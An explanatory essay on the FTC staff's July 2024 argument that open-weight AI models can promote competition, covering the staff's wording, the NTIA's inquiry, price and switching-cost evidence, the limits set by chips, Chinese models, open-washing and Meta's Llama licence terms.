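# The FTC staff's July 2024 case that open-weight AI models can promote competition

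## What the FTC staff published, and what "open weights" means

On 10 July 2024, staff in the Office of Technology of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a blog post called "On Open-Weights Foundation Models". The post covers AI models with publicly downloadable weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The staff argued that these models could increase innovation, competition and consumer choice in AI and lower costs, as open-source software did in computing. They also warned that lower costs and barriers would help people who want to use AI for spam, scams and other harm.

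The FTC enforces two bodies of US law. Under competition law, it can challenge mergers and sue companies that abuse a dominant position, a job it shares with the Justice Department. Under consumer protection law, it polices "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Three weeks after the post appeared, Jung (2024) set out the tests for each in *Comments of Andy Jung at the FTC Open Commission Meeting*. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The post involves both bodies of law, because most of the gains the staff hoped for concern competition and the scams concern consumer protection.

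The Office of Technology is the agency's in-house group of technical experts. The FTC set it up in February 2023 and staffed it with software and privacy engineers, data scientists and investigative journalists. The FTC's *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission* announced the office and put enforcement first among its tasks. The office's technologists help the agency's lawyers determine, for example, whether a company's claims about an AI product are false. They also advise on policy and write for the public, including in blog posts.

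FTC staff wrote the post, and it is not legally binding. The FTC acts as an agency when its commissioners vote, for instance to sue a company or issue a rule. Readers still tended to attribute the post to the agency. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI development, called it "the FTC's recent statement". The FTC (2025) was more careful when it listed its technology work of the previous four years, writing that "staff discussed the benefits and pitfalls" of open-weight models for both competition and consumer protection.

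The agency has since taken the post down, but its main points are still on record because several readers quoted it in the summer of 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, quoted the first sentence. The AI Alliance quoted the last, and Jung quoted several phrases from the text between them. The FTC's blog index also reproduced the first few lines.

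The staff's wording in these quotations is guarded. They opened with the value that "could result" from open-weight models and concluded that the models "have the potential to drive innovation, reduce costs, increase consumer choice". They did not predict these benefits, and in the quoted passages they did not ask the government to make developers release their weights. Some later press accounts said the staff argued that AI models *should* be open source, which is a much stronger position. The staff also named a benefit that has little to do with markets. Some open-weight models run directly on a consumer's own device instead of on someone else's server, which the staff thought could improve privacy and security and make the models easier to audit.

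### Models, weights and the AI stack

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many uses, such as chatbots, coding assistants and tools that sort insurance claims. In a speech on antitrust, Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, described foundation models as software programs that learn from vast amounts of information to predict patterns in data.

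A model's weights store what it learns in training. Before training, the model is a fixed set of arithmetic operations whose numbers start out random. A training program gives it a piece of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts the numbers to reduce that error slightly. After a very large number of these steps, the numbers produce useful predictions, and these final numbers are the weights. Running the finished model means putting new text through the same arithmetic. The weights are very expensive to produce, but anyone who has them, a fairly short program to run them and suitable hardware has a working model.

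Developers of closed models keep the weights file to themselves. OpenAI did this with the models behind ChatGPT, and its customers reached them through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that someone else runs, usually paying by use. The customer sees the inputs and outputs. The provider can raise the price, screen the requests, replace the model with a newer one or close the account. Some providers let customers adjust a closed model through the API, as the NTIA pointed out, but the adjusted model stays with the provider.

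People in the industry also use the term "AI stack" for the layers that an AI product rests on: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The FTC's January 2024 summit on AI had one panel each on hardware and infrastructure, data and models, and consumer applications. Inputs such as chips, cloud computing, data and skilled staff are upstream of a model, and the products that companies build on it are downstream. Releasing weights opens up the model layer but doesn't make chips cheaper, and much of the dispute over the staff's argument is about how much that limits the benefit.

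### What a downloader can and cannot do

For example, the French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server. The download was roughly 90 gigabytes and held about 47 billion weights.

A hospital that downloaded the model could run it on its own machines, without a Mistral account and without patient records leaving the building. Its engineers could look up any weight and record what happened inside the network while it processed a sentence, which a customer using an API generally cannot do. Being able to read all 47 billion weights would not mean they understood them, however. They could also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on their own examples, such as a few thousand discharge letters, to adjust the weights for that task.

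Fine-tuning works just as well for removing a model's refusals, and Mistral could not prevent that once it had released the weights. The NTIA used this release as an example of how a developer cannot rescind access to weights it has published. People who have downloaded them can keep sharing them even if the major distribution sites take them down. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) traced both the benefits and the risks of open models to the fact that anyone can access, inspect or alter the weights.

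The hospital could not recreate Mixtral. The weights are the result of training, but nobody can recover from them the full training text or the sequence of decisions Mistral's engineers made. Mistral published neither its training data nor its training code. Without those and a great deal of computing power, an outsider can neither repeat the training nor check it, for instance to find out whether the training data included questions from a test on which the model later scored well. In its February 2024 request for comment, the NTIA had listed data and code among the things researchers must share for others to reproduce their results.

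### Why the staff did not write "open-source"

Two weeks after the post, Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, explained the choice of words to an audience of start-up founders. She said that the software definition of open source "does not translate neatly to AI" (Khan, 2024, *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*). The FTC would, as a starting point, use "open-weights models" for models whose weights are publicly available, she said.

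In software, a programmer writes source code, and a machine turns it into a program with very little computation. Anyone with the code and a licence to use it can study the program, change it and rebuild it on a laptop. "Open source" could serve as a single label because the licensed code was enough to do all three.

A model can come with some of these freedoms and not others, because its developer can release the code, weights and training data separately. The code is fairly short and of little use alone. The weights are a bit like a finished program without its source code, but fine-tuning makes them much easier to change than a finished program usually is. The data may be secret or legally impossible to share, and rebuilding a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The usual example of a partial release is Meta's LLaMA, from February 2023. Meta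 released the weights and the code that runs the model, but under a licence that ruled out commercial use, according to PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI*. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, did not accept this as open source.

In July 2024 there was no agreed definition of open-source AI. The Open Source Initiative published one that October. According to Fierce Network's *Open-weight AI vs. open-source AI*, it requires that people be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. It also requires the code and detailed information about the training data. Many developers think that is too lenient and want the data itself. People still use the terms inconsistently. Fierce Network lists the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as well-known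 open-source models, while PBS calls both open-weight.

The term "open-weight" has the advantage that anyone can check whether it applies, by seeing whether the public can get the file. Hugging Face, the company whose site hosts many of these files, had defined the term in its *2024 NTIA Response* before the FTC staff used it. The term was still in use in 2026, when the chipmaker NVIDIA put it in the title of an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*.

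Whether a model is open-weight is easy to check, but the term covers very little. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue in *Unbundling AI Openness* that sorting AI into "open" and "closed" is a mistake carried over from software, because an AI system consists of many components, from computing power to labour, that different parties control. They would grade the openness of each component separately. On their view, the FTC's term is an improvement because it names the component it describes, but it still gives only a yes-or-no answer about that one component. A model counts as open-weight even if its training data is secret or its licence forbids companies that might compete with its developer from using it.

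### The occasion

The post came out during a federal inquiry into whether the government should restrict the release of weights at all. An executive order by President Biden had given the Commerce Department until July 2024 to recommend how the government should handle open models, and the NTIA did the work. It asked for public comment in February and received 332 replies, according to its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which it published at the end of July. The FTC's technologists published their post on the competition side of the question three weeks earlier, in time for the NTIA to cite it.

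California was meanwhile debating SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety protocols and held them responsible for certain catastrophic harms. Many people who build on open models feared that no developer would publish weights if it were responsible for how others later used them. Jung, a lawyer at TechFreedom, a think tank generally sceptical of new technology regulation, made this argument to the commissioners on 1 August. Jung praised the post, asked the FTC to rely on its existing powers over unfair and deceptive practices, and described SB 1047 as a scheme to license open-weight models. The bill did not actually require a licence, and developers would have certified their own compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

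On 25 July Khan took up the staff's themes at Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that funds and trains start-ups. The FTC later described the post as building on Khan's own remarks at the January summit about bottlenecks in the AI stack. Speaking to founders as an enforcer, Khan went further than any quoted line of the post, promising that open-weight models could free start-ups from the "arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers". Khan also warned about licences and about firms that start open and close later. The speech got the headlines, and Bloomberg Government's *FTC’s Khan Backs Open AI Models in Bid to Avoid Monopolies* (2024) reported it the same day. The vocabulary was still unsettled, and the article said that open-weight models disclose what a model "was tweaked on" in training, which would be the training data that many open-weight developers withhold.

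### The removal of the post

The FTC's blog index still listed the post in July 2025, six months after President Trump made Andrew Ferguson chair. The post disappeared "sometime in September", according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*, which drew on a WIRED report of October 2025. Two other posts from Lina Khan's time as chair, both about harm to consumers from AI, had disappeared in August. The agency gave no reason, and Gizmodo received an automatic reply about the government shutdown when it asked for one.

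These deletions continued a much larger removal in March 2025, when the FTC deleted more than 300 posts, most of them from Khan's years. Under President Biden, the agency had instead put warning labels on old guidance it no longer agreed with and left the text up, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*, which cites WIRED's reporting. An unnamed FTC source told WIRED that the deletions raised "serious compliance concerns" under two federal laws on government records and data.

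The FTC probably removed the post because it was published under Khan, not because the agency rejected the staff's argument, but the FTC has not explained the removal, so this is a guess. The timing makes a rejection hard to believe. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, encouraged companies to release open models, and Gizmodo found it odd that the FTC would delete a post so close to the plan in substance and even in vocabulary. On 18 September, the same month the post disappeared, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, Gail Slater, told a conference in New York that a truly open model can promote competition. Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025) quotes Slater as saying that the ability to build on such models "removes a significant barrier to entry for startups", which is close to what Khan's staff had argued.

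## Why open weights might widen competition, and how far

The surviving quotations from the staff's post contain their conclusions and little of the reasoning. Khan's speech and the NTIA's report, both from the same month, supply most of the missing steps. The full argument has five premises:

1. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can do it.
2. A company that releases its weights spares others that cost.
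3. Users of open weights can change host or run the model themselves, so the developer cannot cut them off or raise their price.
4. More companies can therefore enter the markets downstream of models.
5. Consumers gain choice, lower prices and, where a model runs on their own device, privacy.

A host is a company that runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it. If the third premise were false, open weights would help competition no more than a cheap closed model, whose owner could raise the price later.

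### The cost of training

An AI model is like a television series in that the first copy is very expensive and further copies cost little. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of the NTIA's July 2024 report, calls such products information goods. It says their markets tend to concentrate because a successful company can spend its earnings on a better next version, which draws more customers away from its rivals. The chapter puts the cost of training GPT-4 at about $100 million. It also estimates that Meta would spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, when the plan for a national computing resource for researchers came to $2.6 billion over six years. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan at Y Combinator*, Khan likewise told founders that the cost of engineers, computing power and data had favoured the biggest technology companies.

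More companies can train a near-leading model than seemed likely in 2024, but the number is still small. Six months after the FTC staff made their case, DeepSeek, a Chinese lab affiliated with a hedge fund, seemed to disprove the first premise. The usual estimate for training the base model behind its R1 was about $5.6 million, against $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1. But Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that this figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and that later analyses raised doubts about DeepSeek's cost claims. Even if the figure is accurate, it covers only one successful run by an experienced team.

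Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to hundreds of models through a single API. The number of companies with a model on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. Of the 85, 75 made open-weight models, while the number of closed developers stayed at ten from April onwards. Some model makers had modified other companies' open weights instead of training from scratch, which is consistent with the second premise, but the count does not separate them. The paper also does not count the companies that build products on top of models, where most of the entry should occur according to the fourth premise.

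### How an open-weight rival limits a closed seller's price

Open weights can lower the price a customer pays even if the customer never uses them. In an invented example, a start-up buys 10 billion tokens a month from a closed seller at $5 per million, or $50,000 a month. (A token is a unit of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) Several hosts offer an equally good open-weight model at $3 per million, or $30,000 a month. Switching would cost the start-up $360,000, because it would have to rewrite its prompts, rebuild its connections to other software and test everything again. Spread over 12 months, that cost is $30,000 a month, or $3 per million tokens.

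At $5 the start-up stays, because switching would save it $20,000 a month and cost it $30,000. But the closed seller has little room to raise the price, because the start-up is indifferent at $6 and leaves above that. If the open-weight model is worth $2 less per million tokens to the start-up, the closed seller can charge up to $8. The most it can charge is the hosts' price plus the switching cost plus the difference in value between the models, all per million tokens.

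| Customer | Hosts' price | Switching cost | Shortfall in value | Closed seller's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start-up, equally good open model | $3 | $3 | $0 | $6 |
| The start-up, open model worth $2 less | $3 | $3 | $2 | $8 |
| A customer ten times larger, same total switching cost | $3 | $0.30 | $0 | $3.30 |
| A new company with nothing to switch | $3 | $0 | $0 | $3 |

New and very large customers have the most bargaining power. If the closed seller wants to keep them and has a single list price, the start-up gets the lower price too, but a seller that negotiates each contract separately can charge the start-up more. The example also leaves out closed rivals, which would limit the seller's price in the same way, so open weights matter most where there are few closed rivals.

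### What has happened to prices

Some evidence of this effect comes from China. *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, cites industry reports that DeepSeek has "anchored" Chinese API prices since early 2025, even for customers who never moved to it.

The evidence from prices is harder to interpret. Demirer and colleagues found that sellers of closed models rarely change a model's price after release, and that new versions often launch at the old version's price. Yet the price of the cheapest model of GPT-4's quality fell to about a thousandth of its original level in two years. Competition from open weights probably contributed, but so did better engineering, and the price data do not separate the two.

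Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, attributes more of the fall to competition. Du finds a break in the price trend in May 2024, when DeepSeek entered at $0.14 per million tokens and OpenAI released GPT-4o at a sixth of GPT-4's original price. This is weak support for crediting open weights, because the test used only 60 prices and the two events happened in the same month. Du also reports that market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index between early 2023 and early 2026. The index adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Du calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated, using an older threshold of 2,500, but under the US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines anything above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

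Open-weight models are clearly cheaper, but the discount varies. Demirer and colleagues put it at about 90% in 2025 for models with equal benchmark scores. The discount was much smaller near the top of the market by September 2026, when the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model and cost 60% as much, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). List prices can also exaggerate the saving. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost half as much per output token as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used many tokens to reach an answer. Running the same set of tests cost only 29% less with Kimi K3, according to Taboga. Kimi K3 was also about half as fast.

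These are all prices companies pay for API access. How much of the saving reaches consumers depends on how hard the companies selling the finished products compete.

### Leaving a closed model

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, even though open-weight models cost 87% less on average and scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science. They estimated that customers worldwide could save $24.8 billion a year by switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks.

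That estimate is probably much too high as a measure of waste. If the open-weight model in the example scored slightly higher than the closed one, the method would count $20,000 a month as a missed saving, though the start-up would have to spend $30,000 a month to get it. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they cannot observe switching costs, trust in a brand or wariness of foreign models. They estimate that open models already save only $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion a year. But that calculation takes closed models' prices as given, so it leaves out any discount that closed sellers offer because of open rivals.

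By Taboga's estimate, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July, even though their traffic almost tripled. In August DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests, and Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the top ten by tokens, seven of them Chinese.

These figures cover only requests that customers route through OpenRouter, so they exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI and organizations, such as hospitals, that run models on their own machines. Nagle and Yue put OpenRouter at just under 1% of the market in 2025. Its customers are disproportionately start-ups, and its single API makes changing models easy, so the switching cost in the example would be close to zero. Although the traffic is good evidence that customers switch models when switching is easy, it is weak evidence about banks or insurers.

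Switching is harder for a company that has built its product around one model. Demirer and colleagues found that even among companies using several models, most sent over 90% of their traffic to one. Switching during a long conversation also costs more, because providers store the processed text and charge much less to reuse it, while a new provider has to process it all again. In an experiment with a history of 200,000 tokens, *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) found that the first request to a new provider cost about 26 times as much as staying. The new provider was otherwise cheaper, so this cost matters for long jobs already under way but hardly at all for new ones. Large savings can outweigh these obstacles. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

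Many companies try open-weight models without putting them into a product. In a 2026 developer survey for Mozilla, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, blames poor tools, because large companies did no better than small ones at getting open models into production. The developers themselves most often complained about the cost of infrastructure and computing (27%), while only 17% said the models were not good enough.

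### Changing hosts, and running a model at home

The third premise is strongest for a company that already uses open weights. It can move to another host and keep the same model, so it has far less to rewrite and test. The NTIA worried that established companies might cut off API access to start-ups that threatened them. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) analyses a supplier that sells API access and also competes with its customers. The supplier can do most harm when a customer's product depends on one model's particular features, and this power weakens as customers become able to switch to other suppliers.

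Customers can choose among several hosts for popular open-weight models. Nagle and Yue found 16 hosts for DeepSeek-V3 but only two for OpenAI's GPT-5, OpenAI itself and its partner Microsoft. The number of hosts on OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 a year later. But Demirer and colleagues also found 137 open-weight models with a single host. Anyone may host those models, but a customer whose host closes would have to find a new one or buy machines. Being able to switch hosts is most useful when a developer raises its prices. DeepSeek, for example, raised its output prices by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6 in August 2026.

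The privacy benefit comes mostly from much weaker models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and will not fit on a phone or a laptop. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the leader, on an index where Kimi K3 had scored 57 at its release. Small models can still be very useful. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on their phone without a signal. But a consumer who wants near-leading quality will normally use a large model through a host, which receives their data.

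### Chips and cloud computing

The NTIA expected open weights to make downstream markets more competitive but to have little effect on the companies that build the most advanced models. It cited Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues' *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) for the downstream gain. Kapoor and colleagues did not expect open models to reduce concentration in chips and cloud computing much. Widder, West and Whittaker had made this objection more strongly in *Open (For Business)* (2023). They argued that even the most open system needs expensive computing power to train and to run for a large public. In comments to the NTIA, the American Civil Liberties Union and others added that the big cloud companies have no duty to host open models and could favour their own.

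The objection has held up well for chips. NVIDIA's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, while use of open-weight models grew fast. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked the capacity to serve them. More companies have entered cloud computing, where most of the new hosts specialise in open-weight models, but they need the same scarce chips as everyone else.

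This is consistent with the claim that more companies can enter downstream, but it limits how much they gain. Computing accounts for most of the hosts' $3 in the example. If chip makers or cloud companies raise their prices, every host has to charge more, and the closed seller can then charge more too. Khan had promised start-ups freedom from both closed developers and "cloud gatekeepers", but open weights reduce dependence on closed developers much more than on cloud companies.

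### The comparison with open-source software

The staff's opening sentence relied on the history of open-source software, which supports part of the argument. Free web-server software helped create the commercial internet, and companies of every size built on it. Taboga argues that profits then moved to whatever remained scarce, such as support, databases and cloud services, and that the same is now happening in AI. But the NTIA pointed out that a few companies came to dominate the technology sector during the same years in which open-source software flourished.

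The comparison with open-source software is weak in other ways. Serving one more visitor from a web server costs almost nothing, while every answer from a large model uses expensive chips. Volunteers can write and improve software, but Taboga notes that leading open-weight models come from costly corporate training runs and that companies publish them for strategic reasons. Open-source programmers can also learn from users' reports where their software fails and adopt users' corrections. Developers of open-weight models generally do not see how people use the copies, the NTIA pointed out, whereas a closed developer can learn from every conversation on its service.

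Developers also have to fund their next models. The NTIA warned that reliance on open models could weaken the incentive for expensive research, since a developer that gives away its weights competes with hosts that paid nothing for the training. There is little sign so far that closed developers are investing less. Funding is a harder problem for open developers, which had about 20% of the usage but 4% of the revenue in figures cited in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. DeepSeek's price rise and Kimi K3's fairly high launch price are both consistent with a need for more income from their models, though neither proves it.

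### Chinese models and the NTIA's forecast

The NTIA's expectation that open weights would have little effect on the frontier looks doubtful now that Chinese labs release models close to it. How close they are depends on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, dates an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they keep private.

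Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Barry puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, so the secret tests are probably the better guide.

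The lag was already small in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 and the NTIA published its report. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind by Raschka's measure, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its own release. But several companies now release such models, and many more customers use them.

This has affected the frontier industry more than the NTIA expected. OpenAI released its own open-weight models in 2025. When Kimi K3 came out, shares in its Chinese rivals Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%, while futures tied to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5% and 2%. Taboga interprets these falls as a sign that open weights hurt companies that sell little besides a model, but cautions that other news, including the war between the US and Iran, moved markets at the same time.

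The NTIA based its forecast on the view that downloading weights would not give outsiders the computing power to build a leading model. That still looks right, since the companies now near the frontier paid for large training runs themselves. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of also training on millions of answers from Claude. If that is true, they had help from a closed model's API, which is not evidence that open weights help companies catch up. The Chinese releases therefore show mainly that well-funded labs chose to publish their weights. A start-up choosing a model today benefits either way, but only as long as a few companies keep paying for new models and giving them away.

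## When openness fails: labels, licences, reversals and harm to consumers

Developers can stop publishing weights, but the benefits the staff hoped for can also be lost while the weights are still public. A developer may call a model open source when it isn't, or attach a licence that keeps rivals out. Criminals can download a free model as easily as start-ups can. In the surviving quotations from their post, the staff mention only the criminal uses. Khan repeated that warning two weeks later and also warned about restrictive licences and companies that start open and become closed once they are dominant. Neither the staff in those quotations nor Khan in her speech discussed false labels directly, though the FTC avoided the most common one by writing "open-weights" instead of "open-source".

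### False labels and partial releases

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) defines open-washing, roughly, as marketing an AI system as open to win over customers or regulators while withholding parts that outsiders need to examine or reuse it. A start-up that picks an "open-source" model expects to be free to use it for any purpose. If it discovers a restriction only after building a product around the model, it has to accept the restriction or pay to switch. The label can also bring legal advantages, since the EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties.

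The best-known dispute is about Meta's Llama models. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, Mark Zuckerberg praised open source for driving innovation. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the licence required the very largest companies to ask Meta for permission and barred everyone from using Llama 2 to improve other language models. The Open Source Initiative argues that Meta's Llama licences do not meet its definition of open source, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). The definition forbids discrimination against persons or groups, which rules out special terms for the largest companies, and against fields of endeavour, which rules out a list of banned uses.

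A partial release with an accurate label is not open-washing. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls the model "open-weight", which is true despite the licence's commercial limits. The Open Source Initiative does not object to such releases. Its *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) supports calls for more American open models and lists open-source AI and open-weight models separately.

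Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's AI definition requires. By that standard, "open source" would be the wrong label for all sixteen. But a developer that promised only weights has kept its promise, so the finding does not establish sixteen cases of open-washing. Mozilla also describes a more complete release, from a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code.

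Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a false claim of openness would be deceptive if it were likely to mislead reasonable customers about something material, meaning something that matters to their decision. If a developer advertised a model as "free for any commercial use" but its licence barred products that compete with the developer's own, a start-up that chose the model because of the advertisement would have a good complaint. The developer could point to the licence, but the 1983 statement says that accurate fine print may not correct a false headline.

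A bare claim that a model is "open source" would be harder to challenge. People still dispute what open-source AI means, so a developer could argue that reasonable customers did not expect to receive the training data, although the Open Source Initiative's definition has weakened that defence. The claim is easier to challenge if the licence bans certain customers or uses, because such bans conflict with what "open source" had meant in software for decades.

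The FTC has taken a broad view of deception by AI companies. In January 2024 it warned companies selling access to models that they could break the law through omissions as well as explicit promises, as MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reported. In 2026 it proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI outputs. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the statement would let a company put other goals ahead of accuracy only if it clearly told users it was doing so, and a disclaimer buried in the terms of service would not be enough. The same reasoning would count against hiding a restriction in a model's licence.

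The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argues that the proposal's theory of deception fails on its own terms and that the First Amendment protects developers' choices about what their models produce. The First Amendment objection is much weaker for false statements about a licence, which are ordinary advertising.

### Licences that keep rivals out

Khan warned that a developer could publish a model's weights under terms that "ultimately restrict developers from using it to meaningfully compete". Meta's Llama 3 licence, from April 2024, had such a term in force when the FTC staff published their post. It banned users from using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped the ban in the Llama 3.1 licence on 23 July, two days before Khan's speech. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) shows the change by comparing the two texts. The ban still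 applies to Llama 3 itself, because each version has its own licence.

A ban on training matters because many companies train smaller models on a large model's answers. A start-up might have a large model answer 100,000 customer questions and then train a smaller, cheaper model on the answers. If the licence forbids this, the start-up can still build products on the large model, but it will find it harder to develop its own models. The ban therefore mainly harms competition among models rather than competition in applications.

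Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) allows such training, but if the start-up releases the small model to others, the model's name must begin with "Llama". If a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users across their products when Llama 4 came out, the company must also ask Meta for permission, which Meta can refuse at its sole discretion.

Meta counts users in the month before the release. A start-up that passed 700 million users three years later could therefore keep using Llama 4, but it would need permission to use a later version with the same clause. A very large company that bought the start-up would probably need permission too, which could make the start-up a little harder to sell.

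Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that Meta released in August 2026, has none of these limits. Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model* that Meta licensed the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

| Term | Llama 3 (April 2024) | Llama 4 (April 2025) | Apache 2.0, for Muse Glimmer (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Need Meta's permission | Need Meta's permission | Same rights as everyone |
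| Training other language models | Banned | Allowed, with a naming rule | Allowed |
| Banned uses | Listed in a use policy | Listed in a use policy | None |
| Can Meta end the licence at will? | No, only for a breach or certain lawsuits | No, only for a breach or certain lawsuits | No, the copyright licence is irrevocable |

According to *The Llama 4 Herd*, Meta's Llama 4 terms also withheld rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union. European consumers could still use products that other companies built with the models. The exclusion restricted European start-ups much more than the 700-million-user rule did.

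A licence limit that applies only to the largest companies leaves nearly every start-up free to use the model. It may even help start-ups, since their largest rivals need permission to use the same model. But some of those rivals are also cloud companies that host models for start-ups. The NTIA cited a 2023 report that Meta would charge the largest cloud companies for Llama 2. Those companies could pass such a fee on to customers, although competition from smaller hosts that pay no fee would limit how much they could pass on.

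Meta's October 2026 licence for Muse Spark Open is harder to judge because the announcement does not specify who has to pay. Meta says that the licence has "limited commercial terms" and lets "many developers" use the model for free. If only very large companies have to pay, the licence restricts competition about as much as Llama 4's. If growing start-ups have to pay too, they face the kind of dependence on a developer that open weights were supposed to remove.

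Most developers seem to manage without special terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models (2026)* found use policies on about 21% of the models it examined, counting Google's Gemma family. Developers often write these policies to prevent misuse rather than to exclude rivals. LLM-jp-4, a family of Japanese models, was released under Apache 2.0 instead. Its developers argue in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) that custom licences burden responsible users with legal work, while people who intend harm may ignore them.

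### Open first, closed later

In Khan's account, a company first uses openness to attract developers. As more people build on its technology, it becomes more useful and the company collects more data. Once the company is dominant and its users would find it hard to leave, it closes off access to the technology. Khan said antitrust enforcers were already watching for this and pointed to the FTC's lawsuit against Meta. Facebook had let outside developers build apps that connected to its network, then restricted access for those that challenged it.

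In the FTC's lawsuit against Meta, Judge James Boasberg rejected the claim about app developers in November 2024 and ruled for Meta on the rest of the case a year later. The comparison also has a technical weakness, because Facebook ran the service that the apps needed and could cut them off at once, whereas a developer cannot switch off weights that a start-up has already downloaded. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls open weights the only way for an AI to be truly the user's property. That is a little too strong for Llama, since users must delete it if Meta ends their licence for a breach, but Meta cannot end the licence just because its strategy has changed.

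Meta's record with AI models only partly fits Khan's account. The company published Llama 4's weights in April 2025 but later launched its Muse Spark models without releasing their weights. It then released Muse Glimmer's weights in August 2026 and Muse Spark Open's in October. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the October model as one that Meta had previously kept closed, and Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026) describes the release as a reversal.

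Meta did start open and close later, but it had not, in Khan's phrase, "ridden openness to dominance". Chinese developers made most of the popular open-weight models by 2026, so customers had alternatives. Khan's account also does not explain why Meta opened up again. The episode is better evidence that a company's openness depends on its current strategy than that open releases lead to monopoly.

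In November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Many developers know Qwen as a family of open-weight models, but Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025 while publishing the weights of smaller models. The launch is therefore less of a reversal than it may appear. Alibaba seems to be using the open models to attract developers, some of whom will pay for the closed one. Keeping the top model closed still affects competition, because the most capable Qwen model has only one seller.

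Weights that are already public limit how much a developer can gain by withholding the weights of later models. Suppose the start-up from the earlier price example uses an open-weight model that hosts sell at $3 per million tokens, and the developer then releases a better version without publishing its weights. The start-up could switch easily, since its prompts would still work. But if the improvement is worth only $1 per million tokens to the start-up, the developer can charge it at most $4, because above that the start-up will stay with the old model.

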